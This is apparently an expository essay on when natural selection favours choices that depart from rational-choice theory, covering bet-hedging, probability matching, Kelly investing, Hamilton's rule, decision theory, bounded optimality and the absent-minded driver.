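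A bird that counts its young in the ordinary way could also make the same choices if it misjudged the odds of sun and rain. John McNamara, a mathematical biologist, showed that selection acts as if it gave extra weight to states in which the whole population does badly. To find the weights, we divide each state's probability by its average brood, which gives 0.75/2.25 for sun and 0.25/0.75 for rain. These are equal, so a bird that treated sun and rain as equally likely would be indifferent between the valley and the plateau. Its belief would be false, like Ada's belief in lions, and we should not credit the bird with good judgment just because the error kept its type going.

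Grafen also objects to the usual name for coin-flipping, *bet-hedging*, because it suggests that an individual should avoid variation in its own number of young. Birds of another type could divide their nests, with three-quarters of each brood in the valley and the rest on the plateau. Each of these birds would have 2.25 young on average in the sun and 0.75 in the rain, so it would never lose everything, while each coin-flipper has either 3 or 0. Both types multiply by the same amounts every year, so neither displaces the other, and reducing the variation in each bird's own number of young brings no advantage.

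Biologists want to explain animals' behaviour by asking what each animal would do if it were trying to maximise something. Grafen shows that they can do this even when risk is shared, which had seemed impossible. The quantity to maximise is relative fitness, and the result holds provided that selection can also produce types that mix the available behaviours in any proportion. An animal that in effect flips a coin to choose its behaviour then need not be making a sacrifice.

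However, nobody need care about relative fitness. A couple who want three children, for example, would not be satisfied with fewer just because those children made up an unusually large share of a small generation. Okasha points out that tracking relative fitness would be very demanding, and probably impossible for most organisms, since it depends on how many offspring everyone else has. Selection may have been able to produce only creatures that care about their own offspring, or about things like food and sex. If so, he thinks, we should expect to find creatures that violate expected utility theory. He adds that this would not show that the particular violations psychologists have found in people arose this way.

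Expected relative fitness identifies the mix at which no choice scores above 1, but it doesn't explain why a type that never uses the coin disappears. At the 75% mix, a single bird scores 1 wherever it nests, so it has no reason of its own to use a coin, let alone one with those odds. A rare type that always nested in the valley would also score 1, yet it would die out in the first rainy year. The product of its yearly growth explains its extinction.

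### Probability matching

Choosing the valley three times in four has the same form as probability matching, in which people guess "left" about as often as the left-hand light comes on. Gigerenzer's claim that matching can be evolutionarily stable need not depend on competition for food, because shared risk can also make it stable. In that case, matching may leave the individual with fewer offspring.

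Brennan and Lo propose that probability matching arose from risk shared by a whole lineage. In their model, each individual chooses once between two actions, and its offspring choose with the same probabilities. Suppose each action leaves the same number of young when it succeeds and none when it fails, and one always succeeds when the other fails. Then the best fraction f of individuals to take an action equals the probability p that it succeeds. The model doesn't require learning, or even a nervous system. Matching has been reported in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and Brennan and Lo suggest that it has a common and ancient origin.

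However, exact matching is best only if birds in the wrong place raise no chicks. If they raise half a chick on average, the best share in the valley rises from 75% to 85%. If they raise one, it rises to 100%. Brennan and Lo count this variation in the model's favour, because experiments do not always find exact matching either. But it makes the explanation hard to test, since nobody knows how many young our ancestors lost by choosing the wrong site, and different guesses lead to different predictions of how much matching to expect.

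The stakes in the laboratory also differ from those in the valley. A bird nests once, and its whole line may depend on the result. A subject guessing between two lights makes dozens of guesses, keeps whatever each one earns, and loses very little by a wrong one. Always guessing "left" can't ruin him, so even if shared risk produced a tendency to randomise, he would be randomising where it serves no purpose.

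People also seem to match probabilities without first weighing the alternatives. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes an experiment with ten pairs of cups, each containing one green and one red cup. A die with seven green faces and three red ones had decided which cup in each pair hid a dollar. Subjects guessed the location of all ten dollars before anyone turned the cups over. Choosing green every time earns $7 on average, while matching, by choosing seven greens and three reds, earns $5.80. Both strategies were common. When the experimenters then described the two strategies, over 40% of those who had matched picked "always green" as the one that would earn more. Subjects who instead compared the strategies before playing matched less often.

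Koehler and James conclude that matching comes to mind more easily. People expect about seven greens in ten and plan their guesses to fit. This would be sensible if the task were to predict the total number of greens.

In 2003, West and Stanovich published a study of who matches, with 1,557 university students in three experiments. In the first, 445 students imagined a die with four red faces and two green ones. They were asked to suppose that someone would roll it 60 times and pay them a dollar for each correct prediction, and that they wanted to make as much money as possible. Predicting red every time earns $40 on average, and matching, which here means predicting red 40 times and green 20 times, earns about $33.

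| Strategy | Students | Average SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict red | 150 | 1,215 |
| Predict red twice as often as green | 168 | 1,161 |
| Three strategies based on runs or intuition | 127 | 1,147 to 1,163 |

The maximisers scored 54 points higher on the SAT than the matchers, although both groups had taken about the same amount of mathematics. Given the spread of scores, a randomly chosen maximiser would outscore a randomly chosen matcher about 65% of the time. Men maximised twice as often as women (54% against 27%), and differences in SAT scores did not fully explain this gap. In the second experiment, 280 of 715 students maximised and 260 matched. In the third, students predicted each card in a shuffled pack of seven "a" cards and three "b" cards, and only half as many maximised as matched. In both kinds of task, the maximisers had higher test scores.

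These results are easier to interpret than those for Linda or the cab, because the instructions fix the goal. Predicting red every time clearly earns more money. The second experiment gives some idea of why students chose otherwise. Matchers agreed more than maximisers (an average of 4.62 against 3.06 on a six-point scale) that one should predict red on two-thirds of the rolls because two-thirds will come up red. They were also more inclined to believe that green becomes more likely after a long run of red. So many of them seem to have wanted the money but misjudged how to get it.

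West and Stanovich describe matching as the evolutionarily rational response and maximising as the instrumentally rational one. Maximising is instrumentally rational in this task, but their scores don't show that matching is evolutionarily rational. They would have found the same scores if matching were a by-product of some other habit and had never helped anyone's genes spread.

One possible explanation for that habit is a search for patterns. Someone who suspects a hidden order in the lights will try out different sequences, and any plausible sequence must contain about 30% of the rarer light. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, report that earlier researchers found people maximise more when a second task occupies their verbal memory, presumably because it stops them from looking for patterns. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea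 that matching is always the lazy answer and maximising the thoughtful one, since distracted people should then deliberate less and match more.

An experiment could introduce shared risk directly by having groups of people bet on outcomes, with the whole group losing its stake if everyone in it guesses wrong. In one condition a single die would decide the result for the whole group, and in the other each person would have a separate die. Neither pattern-seeking nor a simple expectation of seven greens in ten predicts that people would adjust their guesses to this difference. Even if they did, they might only be taking sensible care of the group's money.

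### What markets select

An investor's wealth multiplies from year to year much as a lineage does. Suppose an investor puts part of her wealth into a "valley" asset, which returns $3 for every dollar in a sunny year and nothing in a rainy one, and the rest into a "plateau" asset that does the reverse. If she reinvests everything, her wealth follows the same equation as the birds' numbers, and it grows fastest when she puts 75% in the valley and 25% in the plateau. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956. The *Kelly rule* is to choose the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) uses this resemblance to apply lessons from investing to population biology.

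Unlike a bird, the investor can own both assets at once, so she doesn't need to flip a coin to choose between them. The money that grows is also her own, so diversifying may be what she wants.

Not every rational investor should want this, though. As Brennan and Lo note, the economist Paul Samuelson objected that the Kelly rule is best only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Suppose Clara is more cautious than that, and her utility is −1/w, where w is her wealth. Halving her wealth then lowers her utility by twice as much as doubling it would raise it, while for a Kelly investor the two changes are equal in size. Clara's expected utility is highest if she puts about 63% in the valley asset. Her wealth then grows by a factor of 1.66 a year instead of 1.71, and after fifty typical years a Kelly investor who started with the same amount has more than four times as much.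 Clara has not made a mistake, because she values the reduced risk more than the lost growth.

In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, investors all reinvest the same share of their wealth, and whoever is closest to the Kelly rule comes to own the market. That investor need not be the one who reasons best. Suppose Dan has logarithmic utility but wrongly thinks the chance of sun is 70%. He puts 70% of his money in the valley asset, and his wealth grows by 1.70 a year. Clara has the right probability and chooses the right portfolio for her own goals, yet Dan's share of their combined wealth approaches 100%. Blume and Easley concluded more generally that a rule can be fit without being rational, and vice versa.

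In 2006 they let investors decide how much to save, and the result was more favorable to rationality. If people can trade on every possible event, and the economy's total resources neither vanish nor grow without limit, attitudes to risk no longer determine who survives. Among equally patient investors, those with accurate beliefs survive and take almost everything from those with less accurate ones. Clara can now make up for a cautious portfolio by saving more, and Dan's mistake about the sun eventually ruins him.

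However, patience can outweigh accuracy. In this model, Dan's error of five percentage points costs him about 0.6% a year relative to someone with correct beliefs. If he discounts the future by 1% a year less than Clara does, he ends up with nearly all the wealth despite his mistake. And if some events are impossible to bet on, investors with false beliefs may save so much because of those beliefs that they drive out investors with accurate ones. Brennan and Lo also cite work by Leonid Kogan and colleagues in which irrational traders affect prices even after their wealth has become negligible.

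Success in the market is measured by share of total wealth, which an investor may care little about. If Clara is impatient because she would rather spend her money while she is young enough to travel, she will get the holidays she wanted while her share gradually shrinks toward zero.

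## How interaction with relatives and copies changes the best choice

The birds that nest in the valley share the same weather, but no bird's choice affects how many young another raises. Many animals do affect one another's reproduction, and the animals they affect are often relatives. Selection can then favour an act that, whatever the other animal does, leaves an individual with fewer offspring than the alternative would.

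The prisoner's dilemma is enough to show how interaction with relatives and copies changes the best choice, if payoffs are counted in offspring and each animal inherits whether it cooperates or defects. An animal that cooperates has 1 fewer offspring, and its partner has 2 more. When pairs form at random, defectors take over.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that pairs do not form at random. Let x be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and y the probability that a defector's partner does. Any animal with a cooperating partner receives 2, and cooperators also pay 1. On average, then, cooperators get 2x − 1 and defectors get 2y, so cooperators do better if

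2x − 1 > 2y, or 2(x − y) > 1.

The difference x − y is the *assortment*, r. It is 0 when pairs form at random and 1 when each type meets only itself. Cooperators therefore do better when 2r exceeds 1, which means when r is above ½. For any benefit b and cost c, the condition is

rb > c.

Biologists call this *Hamilton's rule*, after W. D. Hamilton, who introduced it in 1964.

For example, suppose each animal has a 60% chance of getting a partner of its own type and otherwise gets one at random from the whole population. Then r is 0.6.

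| Share of cooperators | x | y | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Cooperators lead by 0.2 in both rows, so they spread until there are no defectors left. If r were 0.4, defectors would lead by 0.2 and cooperation would disappear. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, show that the speed of this change is proportional to rb − c. With a baseline of one offspring each, cooperators in the first row would grow from 10% to 11.6% of the population in one generation. Their derivation assumes that r stays the same as cooperators spread, which is reasonable if r depends on something like how far the young move from home.

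Kinship is the most familiar source of assortment. Early work often defined r by pedigree, as the chance that two relatives share a gene through common descent. This is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for a grandparent and grandchild. Hamilton pointed out in 1975 that assortment can also arise without kinship. Altruists might recognise each other, or a gene that makes animals helpful might also make them prefer a certain habitat, so they end up as neighbours.

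In 1971 Hamilton applied his rule to a prisoner's dilemma between siblings. His payoffs were the ones used here with 2 added to each. Siblings fell exactly on the threshold, so they had no incentive either to help their partner or to let them down.

### Fitness conditional on type

The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that biologists who deal with assortment are using a formula from decision theory. He set this out in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), whose title refers to *The Logic of Decision*, the book in which Richard Jeffrey developed the evidential theory. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, gives a short version. When pairs form at random, a biologist can weight each possible partner by its share of the population, and the weights are the same for every type. With assortment, the weights have to be the probabilities of meeting each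 partner given one's own type:

Fitness(B) = Σ pr(partner is Aᵢ | own type is B) × (offspring of B when paired with Aᵢ)

This is the formula of evidential decision theory (EDT), with inherited types in place of acts and offspring in place of utility. The thresholds for cooperating also agree. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, EDT recommends cooperating when the probability q that the other player makes the same choice is above ¾. If q is the same for both types, then x = q and y = 1 − q, so r = 2q − 1, and r is above ½ exactly when q is above ¾.

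Causal decision theory (CDT) forbids cooperating at any value of r, because a player's choice can't influence the partner's. So selection can produce a population of animals that all do what CDT forbids. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms discusses cases where evolution supports rational choice and cases where it doesn't. He thought that theories of evolution and theories of rational choice answer different questions, and he did not conclude that evolution had settled Newcomb's problem in favour of taking one box.

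In the population with 10% cooperators, a cooperator expects 0.28. Suppose that one cooperator defects just once, because of an accident unrelated to its genes. Its partner is still 64% likely to cooperate, so it expects 2 × 0.64 = 1.28. Defectors average only 0.08, because most of them have defectors for partners. Selection therefore favors cooperators, who average more than defectors (0.28 against 0.08), while CDT recommends defecting, because this animal would get more by defecting than by cooperating (1.28 against 0.28).

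EDT doesn't necessarily recommend the act that selection favors here. If an animal's act is its only evidence about its type, then cooperating is evidence that its partner is a cooperator too, and EDT recommends it. But the animal may already feel inclined to cooperate, and so know that its partner is probably a cooperator. The chance of that is then 64% whether it cooperates or defects, so EDT recommends defecting. The probabilities in Skyrms's formula describe which animals meet. They give an animal a reason to choose one act over the other only if it has to rely on its own act to learn about its partner.

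### Sober's test

Biologists often work out what selection will favour by imagining themselves in the animal's place. A deer that wanted as many fawns as possible would want legs long enough to outrun wolves, if growing them took few resources, and selection tends to give deer such legs. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification, and in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998) he asked when it works. In Okasha and Martens's wording, his test is that selection favours a trait if and only if a rational individual seeking to maximise its fitness would choose it over the alternatives.

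In the prisoner's dilemma, when assortment (r) is high, selection favours a different choice from the one an individual would make if it wanted as many offspring as possible. At r = 0.6, cooperation spreads, but such an individual would defect, because defecting yields one more offspring whatever its partner does. Below r = ½, selection also favours defecting, so the two choices match.

Sober noted that this conclusion follows only if dominance reasoning is correct, and he knew that Newcomb's problem had led some philosophers to reject such reasoning. Someone who thinks rational agents follow EDT can say that the imagined individual would cooperate. This reply works only if the individual has no way to learn its type except by acting, so it doesn't apply to an animal that can feel its own inclinations.

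Sober also raised the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who know that they will play exactly ten rounds should both defect in the tenth, because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, they should defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But suppose selection acts on two inherited strategies, always defecting and *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players get 10 points each, and two defectors get 0. When the two strategies meet, tit for tat loses 1 and the defector gains 2. If a share s of the population plays tit for tat and pairs form at random, tit for tat averages 11s − 1 and defectors average 2s, so tit for tat spreads once more than one animal in nine plays it.

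This case is a weaker example of the conflict than the single round, because the players and the population do not have the same alternatives. The players can consider cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which would earn 11 points against tit for tat. If a mutation produced that strategy, it would also spread at first, and a strategy that defected one round earlier could spread after it. If the players had only the same two strategies as the population, and expected more than a ninth of the others to play tit for tat, a rational fitness-seeker would also choose tit for tat. In the single round, the players and the population have the same alternatives, and the conflict remains.

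### An animal that values its relatives' offspring

Sober's rational individual wants offspring of its own. If it also values its partner's offspring, it can follow CDT and still do what selection favours. Okasha and Martens let each player's utility be its own payoff plus r times its partner's, which is one way to express *inclusive fitness*. At r = 0.6, the game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
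|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| **Defect** | 1.4 | 0 |

If both cooperate, for instance, each gets 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. Cooperating is now better by 0.2 whatever the other player does, so it dominates defecting, and a player doesn't need to reason about what its own act reveals. The difference is 2r − 1 with these payoffs and rb − c in general. As long as costs and benefits add up, a rational player with this utility cooperates in exactly the cases where cooperation evolves.

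Johannes Martens develops the connection with CDT in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, comparing two ways of calculating whether altruism spreads. The direct method counts all of an animal's own offspring, including those that result from its partner's help. In the population with 10% cooperators, it gives 0.28 for cooperators and 0.08 for defectors. Hamilton's original method leaves out the offspring that result from others' help and adds r times the offspring that the animal causes others to have. This gives −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. Cooperators lead by 0.2 under both methods, but Martens argues that only Hamilton's clearly separates what an animal causes from what merely accompanies its behaviour. CDT draws the same distinction between an act's effects and what the act indicates.

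Hamilton liked inclusive fitness because people see themselves, rather than their genes, as making decisions, and he wanted a quantity that an individual could be trying to increase. Skyrms finds this picture misleading if readers take it to describe each encounter. Suppose that the gene for cooperating is dominant, so that any animal with one copy cooperates. If an animal cooperates with its brother and the brother defects, the brother doesn't carry the gene, so there seems to be no reason to count half of his offspring as a gain. Skyrms answers that counting them this way makes sense as a correction to the average fitness of a type over many encounters. In this game, applying the correction to each encounter also gives the right answer.

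A real sister's reasons for helping her brother depend on how much she cares about him, not on the average of a type. Suppose that if she cooperates, she loses 1 point and he gains 2. If she cares about his points 0.8 as much as her own, his gain is worth 1.6 to her, so she should cooperate. If she cares only 0.3 as much, it is worth 0.6, and she should defect. She may be rational in both cases, though siblings' genetic relatedness, r, is ½ in each. Inclusive fitness helps explain why she might have come to care about him.

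### Partly Kantian preferences

Adding r times the partner's payoff can give the wrong answer when costs and benefits aren't additive. Skyrms gives an example in which clones play the following game. Each number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 7 | 2 |

Every clone meets its own type, so cooperators have 3 offspring each, defectors have 2, and cooperation spreads. But relatedness (r) is 1, and a clone that valued its partner's offspring as much as its own would compare the pair's totals: 6 if both cooperate, 8 if only one does, and 4 if neither does. It would therefore prefer to defect whenever its partner cooperated, although mixed pairs never occur in this population.

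The economist Theodore Bergstrom (1995) studied a different kind of preference, in which siblings act partly on the question of what would happen if both did the same. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) generalised the idea. In their model, a player's utility from choosing i when the partner chooses j is

U(i, j) = (1 − κ) × V(i, j) + κ × V(i, i),

where V is the player's own payoff and κ (kappa) is between 0 and 1. A player with κ = 0 cares only about what actually happens to it. One with κ = 1 cares only about what would happen if its partner acted as it does, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. Alger and Weibull assumed that players can't observe each other's preferences, and found that selection favours a κ equal to the assortment.

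In the original prisoner's dilemma, this gives the same threshold as Hamilton's rule. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2(1 − κ). If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −(1 − κ) + κ = 2κ − 1 and defecting is worth 0. Cooperating is worth 2κ − 1 more than defecting in both cases, so the player cooperates when κ is above ½. In the clones' game, κ is 1, so the player compares 3 with 2 and cooperates.

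Okasha and Martens prove that this formula, which Alan Grafen suggested in 1979, matches what evolves between two fixed types whether or not payoffs are additive. Inclusive fitness, as they define it, is guaranteed to match only when payoffs are additive. The restriction to fixed types matters because clones that could inherit a coin, as the birds did, would do best with one that made each clone cooperate two-thirds of the time. They would then average 3⅓ offspring instead of 3, because in many pairs one clone would have 7 offspring and the other 1. A clone that maximised inclusive fitness would settle on the same coin, as would a fully Kantian clone that was free to choose among coins.

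One version of Hamilton's rule holds whether or not payoffs are additive, but it doesn't supply a goal. In that version, the benefit B and the cost C are statistical averages over the current population. Suppose that in the original game, with r = 0.3, two cooperators who meet each gain an extra half point. When 10% of the animals cooperate, B is 2.14 and C is 0.86, so rB is only 0.64 and cooperation declines. When 71% cooperate, B is 2.31 and C is 0.69, so rB is about equal to C, and above that share cooperation spreads. An animal that tried to maximise rB − C would have to value its partner's offspring differently as the population changed. Okasha and Martens rule out goals that change in this way, because if a goal may change whenever gene frequencies do, it is trivial to find one that fits.

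When the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are additive, an altruist with the right degree of concern and a partial Kantian with the right κ make the same choices, so a biologist can't tell from these choices what an animal values. An animal could also have a reflex to cooperate while wanting only offspring of its own. The reflex would spread just as well as the altruist's concern, but it would make the animal act against what it wants.

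*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models goals and fitness separately. Each individual inherits a degree of altruism from 0 to 1, which changes how it values the payoffs. Two players then choose rationally by those values, meaning that neither could do better by its own values by changing only its own choice. Selection depends only on the original payoffs, so an individual can be perfectly rational and still have fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour.

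### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

All these cases compare an animal's goals with its fitness, but a gene can also spread while making its carriers less fit. Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass on either with equal probability. A *segregation distorter* is a gene, or a group of linked genes, that gets into more than half of its carrier's eggs or sperm. One in house mice, the t haplotype, damages the sperm that lack it. A male with one copy may pass it to 90% or more of his young.

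Suppose that an ordinary male fathers 10 young and a male with a distorter only 8, because of the damaged sperm. An ordinary gene in the first male goes to 5 of his young on average. The distorter goes to 90% of 8, or 7.2, so it spreads while it is rare. Genes on the second male's other chromosomes go to only 4, and would do better without it. (As the distorter becomes common, more mice inherit two copies, which often kill an embryo or leave a male sterile, and this limits how far it can spread.)

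The mouse's fitness falls from 10 to 8, but if he wants food, warmth and mates, he may get as much of them as before. The couple who use contraception lower their fitness by acting on their goals, and no gene has to gain at the expense of the rest. A gene's success can therefore differ from its carrier's fitness, which can in turn differ from how well the carrier achieves its goals.

Stanovich and West's contrast between genes and persons covers both gaps, but their argument needs only the one between fitness and goals. Even if every gene had an equal chance of reaching the next generation, so that distorters never arose, the couple who forget their decision for an evening and conceive a third child would still have raised their fitness and defeated their own plan. Most of the examples in *The Robot's Rebellion* concern people whose bodies would reproduce perfectly well if they gave in to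 their impulses, although the book's language of replicators and vehicles can give the impression that people need to rebel because their genes spread at their bodies' expense.

Whether cooperation between siblings is an instance of the first gap depends on how biologists measure fitness. Above the threshold, the gene for cooperating spreads even though each cooperative act leaves its carrier with one fewer offspring. This is a gap if fitness means an animal's own number of offspring, but not if it means inclusive fitness, which cooperating raises. Switching to inclusive fitness does not remove the gap for a distorter that makes males less fertile, because the distorter increases its own success by reducing that of the rest of the genome.

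### When an organism counts as an agent

If a mouse contained many distorters, its behaviour would have no single purpose. Samir Okasha argues more generally in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that biologists may treat an evolved thing as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its parts serve one overall goal. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this with psychology, where explanations by beliefs and desires work only if a mind is reasonably unified. Organisms meet Okasha's condition more readily than genes or groups do, and their goal is to increase their fitness.

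Assortment helps explain why an organism can have a goal in Okasha's sense. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, so they are nearly clones, with r close to 1. By Hamilton's rule, selection then favours almost any sacrifice by one cell that helps the others more than it harms the cell itself. A liver cell has no descendants in the next generation, but it helps keep alive a body whose eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Fair inheritance has a similar effect on genes, because if none of them can get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, each spreads mainly when the whole body reproduces. Cancers and distorters are exceptions to this unity. A flock of unrelated birds seldom has a goal in Okasha's sense, because one member can often gain at the expense of the rest.

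Biologists can use Okasha's condition to decide when it is useful to describe an organism as trying to maximise its fitness, but an organism can meet the condition without wanting to maximise its fitness. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers whether statements about an organism's goals are objective facts, a human bias or a valuable heuristic. The heuristic may be all a biologist needs for a mouse that behaves as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness. The couple's wish for no more children, however, is a fact about their minds. They have this wish even though they have as much unity of purpose as any mouse, since their cells cooperate and nearly all their genes have a fair chance of being passed on.

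## Judging a rule and judging the single choices it produces

Selection gave the cooperating siblings a rule, which each of them applied to whichever partner it met. The birds also inherited a rule, one that made them choose at random. Both rules spread even though a single act under either could leave the individual worse off than the alternative. Decision theorists call a rule a *policy* if it fixes what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation the agent may meet. People can also choose their own policies by forming a habit, making a plan or writing a program. The policy and the acts then serve the same person's goals, but the best policy may still lead to acts that look like mistakes.

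### The best program for a machine

A perfectly rational chess program would always make the move with the highest expected utility, given what it had observed. Nobody can write that program, because working out the move takes so long that the program would lose on time. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that some program can always meet. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program that scores best on its machine, in the environments it may face:

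l_opt = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(l, M, E).

Here "argmax" picks the program with the highest V, p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U is a score for everything that happens when program l runs on machine M in E. Perfect rationality uses the same score but maximizes it over every conceivable way of responding to observations, including those no machine could carry out in time.

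One of their examples is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest method finishes in time for 30% of letters, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second method finishes in time for half of them, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and no other sequence of the three methods does better. If the next letter always took exactly 8 seconds, the slowest method would be best.

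A bounded-optimal program can also make choices that are poor given everything it has observed. Suppose the best program for an old computer evaluates endgames with a rough rule, and in one position it gives away a win that anyone could find by looking a little further. Adding an exception for that position would correct the mistake, but the program would still be better without it, because the exception would take up memory or time that is more useful in other positions.

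Judging programs rather than single choices can also change the conclusion about how players should treat each other. Perfectly rational players who know that they will play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma defect in all of them, because each expects the other to defect in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players that are simple automata can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium if they have few enough memory states for the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a player can't count the rounds, so it can't wait until the last one to defect, and the backward reasoning doesn't apply.

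Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function U as external to the agent. U defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it, so a bounded-optimal robot could serve its owner perfectly and have quite different goals of its own. In *Resource Rationality*, the philosopher Icard (2023) describes a similarly flexible "thin" conception of rationality. The theorist may take utility to be fitness, a score that an engineer stipulates, pleasure or preference, and it belongs to the agent on only some of these readings. Bounded optimality becomes a standard of instrumental rationality only when U measures how well the agent's own goals are met.

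### A good rule with circular choices

Some policies look irrational because an observer's description of their choices leaves out too much. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) considers an animal that eats one item at a time while the foods around it appear and disappear.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per unit of time | Chance of vanishing per unit of time |
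|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 50% |
| **B** | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| **C** | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 50% |

A food that has vanished has a 0.1% chance of returning in each unit of time. To gain energy as fast as possible in the long run, the animal should choose as follows:

- Between A and B, it should take B. In the 20 units of time that A requires, it could eat B four times and gain 32 instead of 20.
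- Between B and C, it should take C, which yields energy slightly faster. B will almost certainly still be there afterwards.
- Between A and C, it should take A. Whichever it eats, the other will be gone when it finishes, and it will probably have to wait a long time for more food. A gives it 2 more units of energy, and the extra time costs it only about half a unit on average, because there would rarely have been anything else to eat.

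So the animal prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. If all three foods are present it should take C, although it would take A if B were missing. This breaks another axiom that economists often impose, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the rest.

The same thing can happen to people. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because houses take different lengths of time to renovate, her preference between two of them may depend on what else is for sale. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found another way an option can matter without being chosen: its presence can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

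None of these choices is bad for the animal that makes it. As with the bird that occasionally revisits its poorest feeding site, the circle disappears if we describe the options in full, since "A, with nothing to eat afterwards" is a different prospect from "A, while B is waiting". (McNamara and colleagues' rule maximises the rate of food gain, which usually helps an animal to reproduce but isn't the same quantity as fitness.)

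### The absent-minded driver

A better description doesn't remove the conflict when an agent has to apply one rule at moments it can't tell apart. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second motorway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

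If he plans always to continue he gets 1, and if he plans always to leave he gets 0. He can do better by tossing a weighted coin at each exit. If p is the probability of continuing, the plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. If he instead tossed one coin in the bar to choose between always continuing and always leaving, his expected payoff would never exceed 1. Tossing at each exit helps because it lets him act differently at two exits he can't tell apart. The birds' inherited coin also helped by making individuals with the same rule act differently.

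Now he reaches an exit. Over many trips he would see the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he sees are first exits. Suppose he uses this probability to choose a new p for the rest of the journey. His expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

since at the second exit he gets 1 for continuing and 4 for leaving. This is highest at p = ⅓, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to ⅔. He therefore seems to gain by changing his plan, though his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. But if he reasons like this on every trip, and so always continues with probability ⅓, he averages only 1.

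The calculation goes wrong because the figure of three-fifths assumes that he continues with probability ⅔ whenever he sees the first exit. If he continues with probability ⅓ instead, three-quarters of the exits he sees are first exits, and the same calculation recommends continuing with probability ½. The calculation recommends the same probability it assumes only when that probability is 4/9. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, get about 0.53 by letting the driver's belief about where he is change with the probability of continuing that he is considering.

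| Probability of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ | best plan in the bar | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | belief changes with the choice | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | plan that survives recalculation | 1.19 |
| ⅓ | one recalculation, starting from ⅔ | 1.00 |

Milano and Perea argue that only their answer protects the driver from any series of bets on which he is sure to lose. But following it lowers his average payoff, which matters to a driver who cares how his trips turn out. Their calculation in effect divides the payoff of a trip by the number of exits he sees on it, and he has no obvious reason to value trips that way.

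Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency between planning and acting. At an exit, they argue, the driver can decide only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he would continue there with probability ⅔. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now and this is the first exit, he can expect ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 from the next one, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two are equal, and he has no reason to abandon the plan. (He has no reason to toss the coin either. A bird at the 75% mix was in the same position, since it did equally well wherever it nested.)

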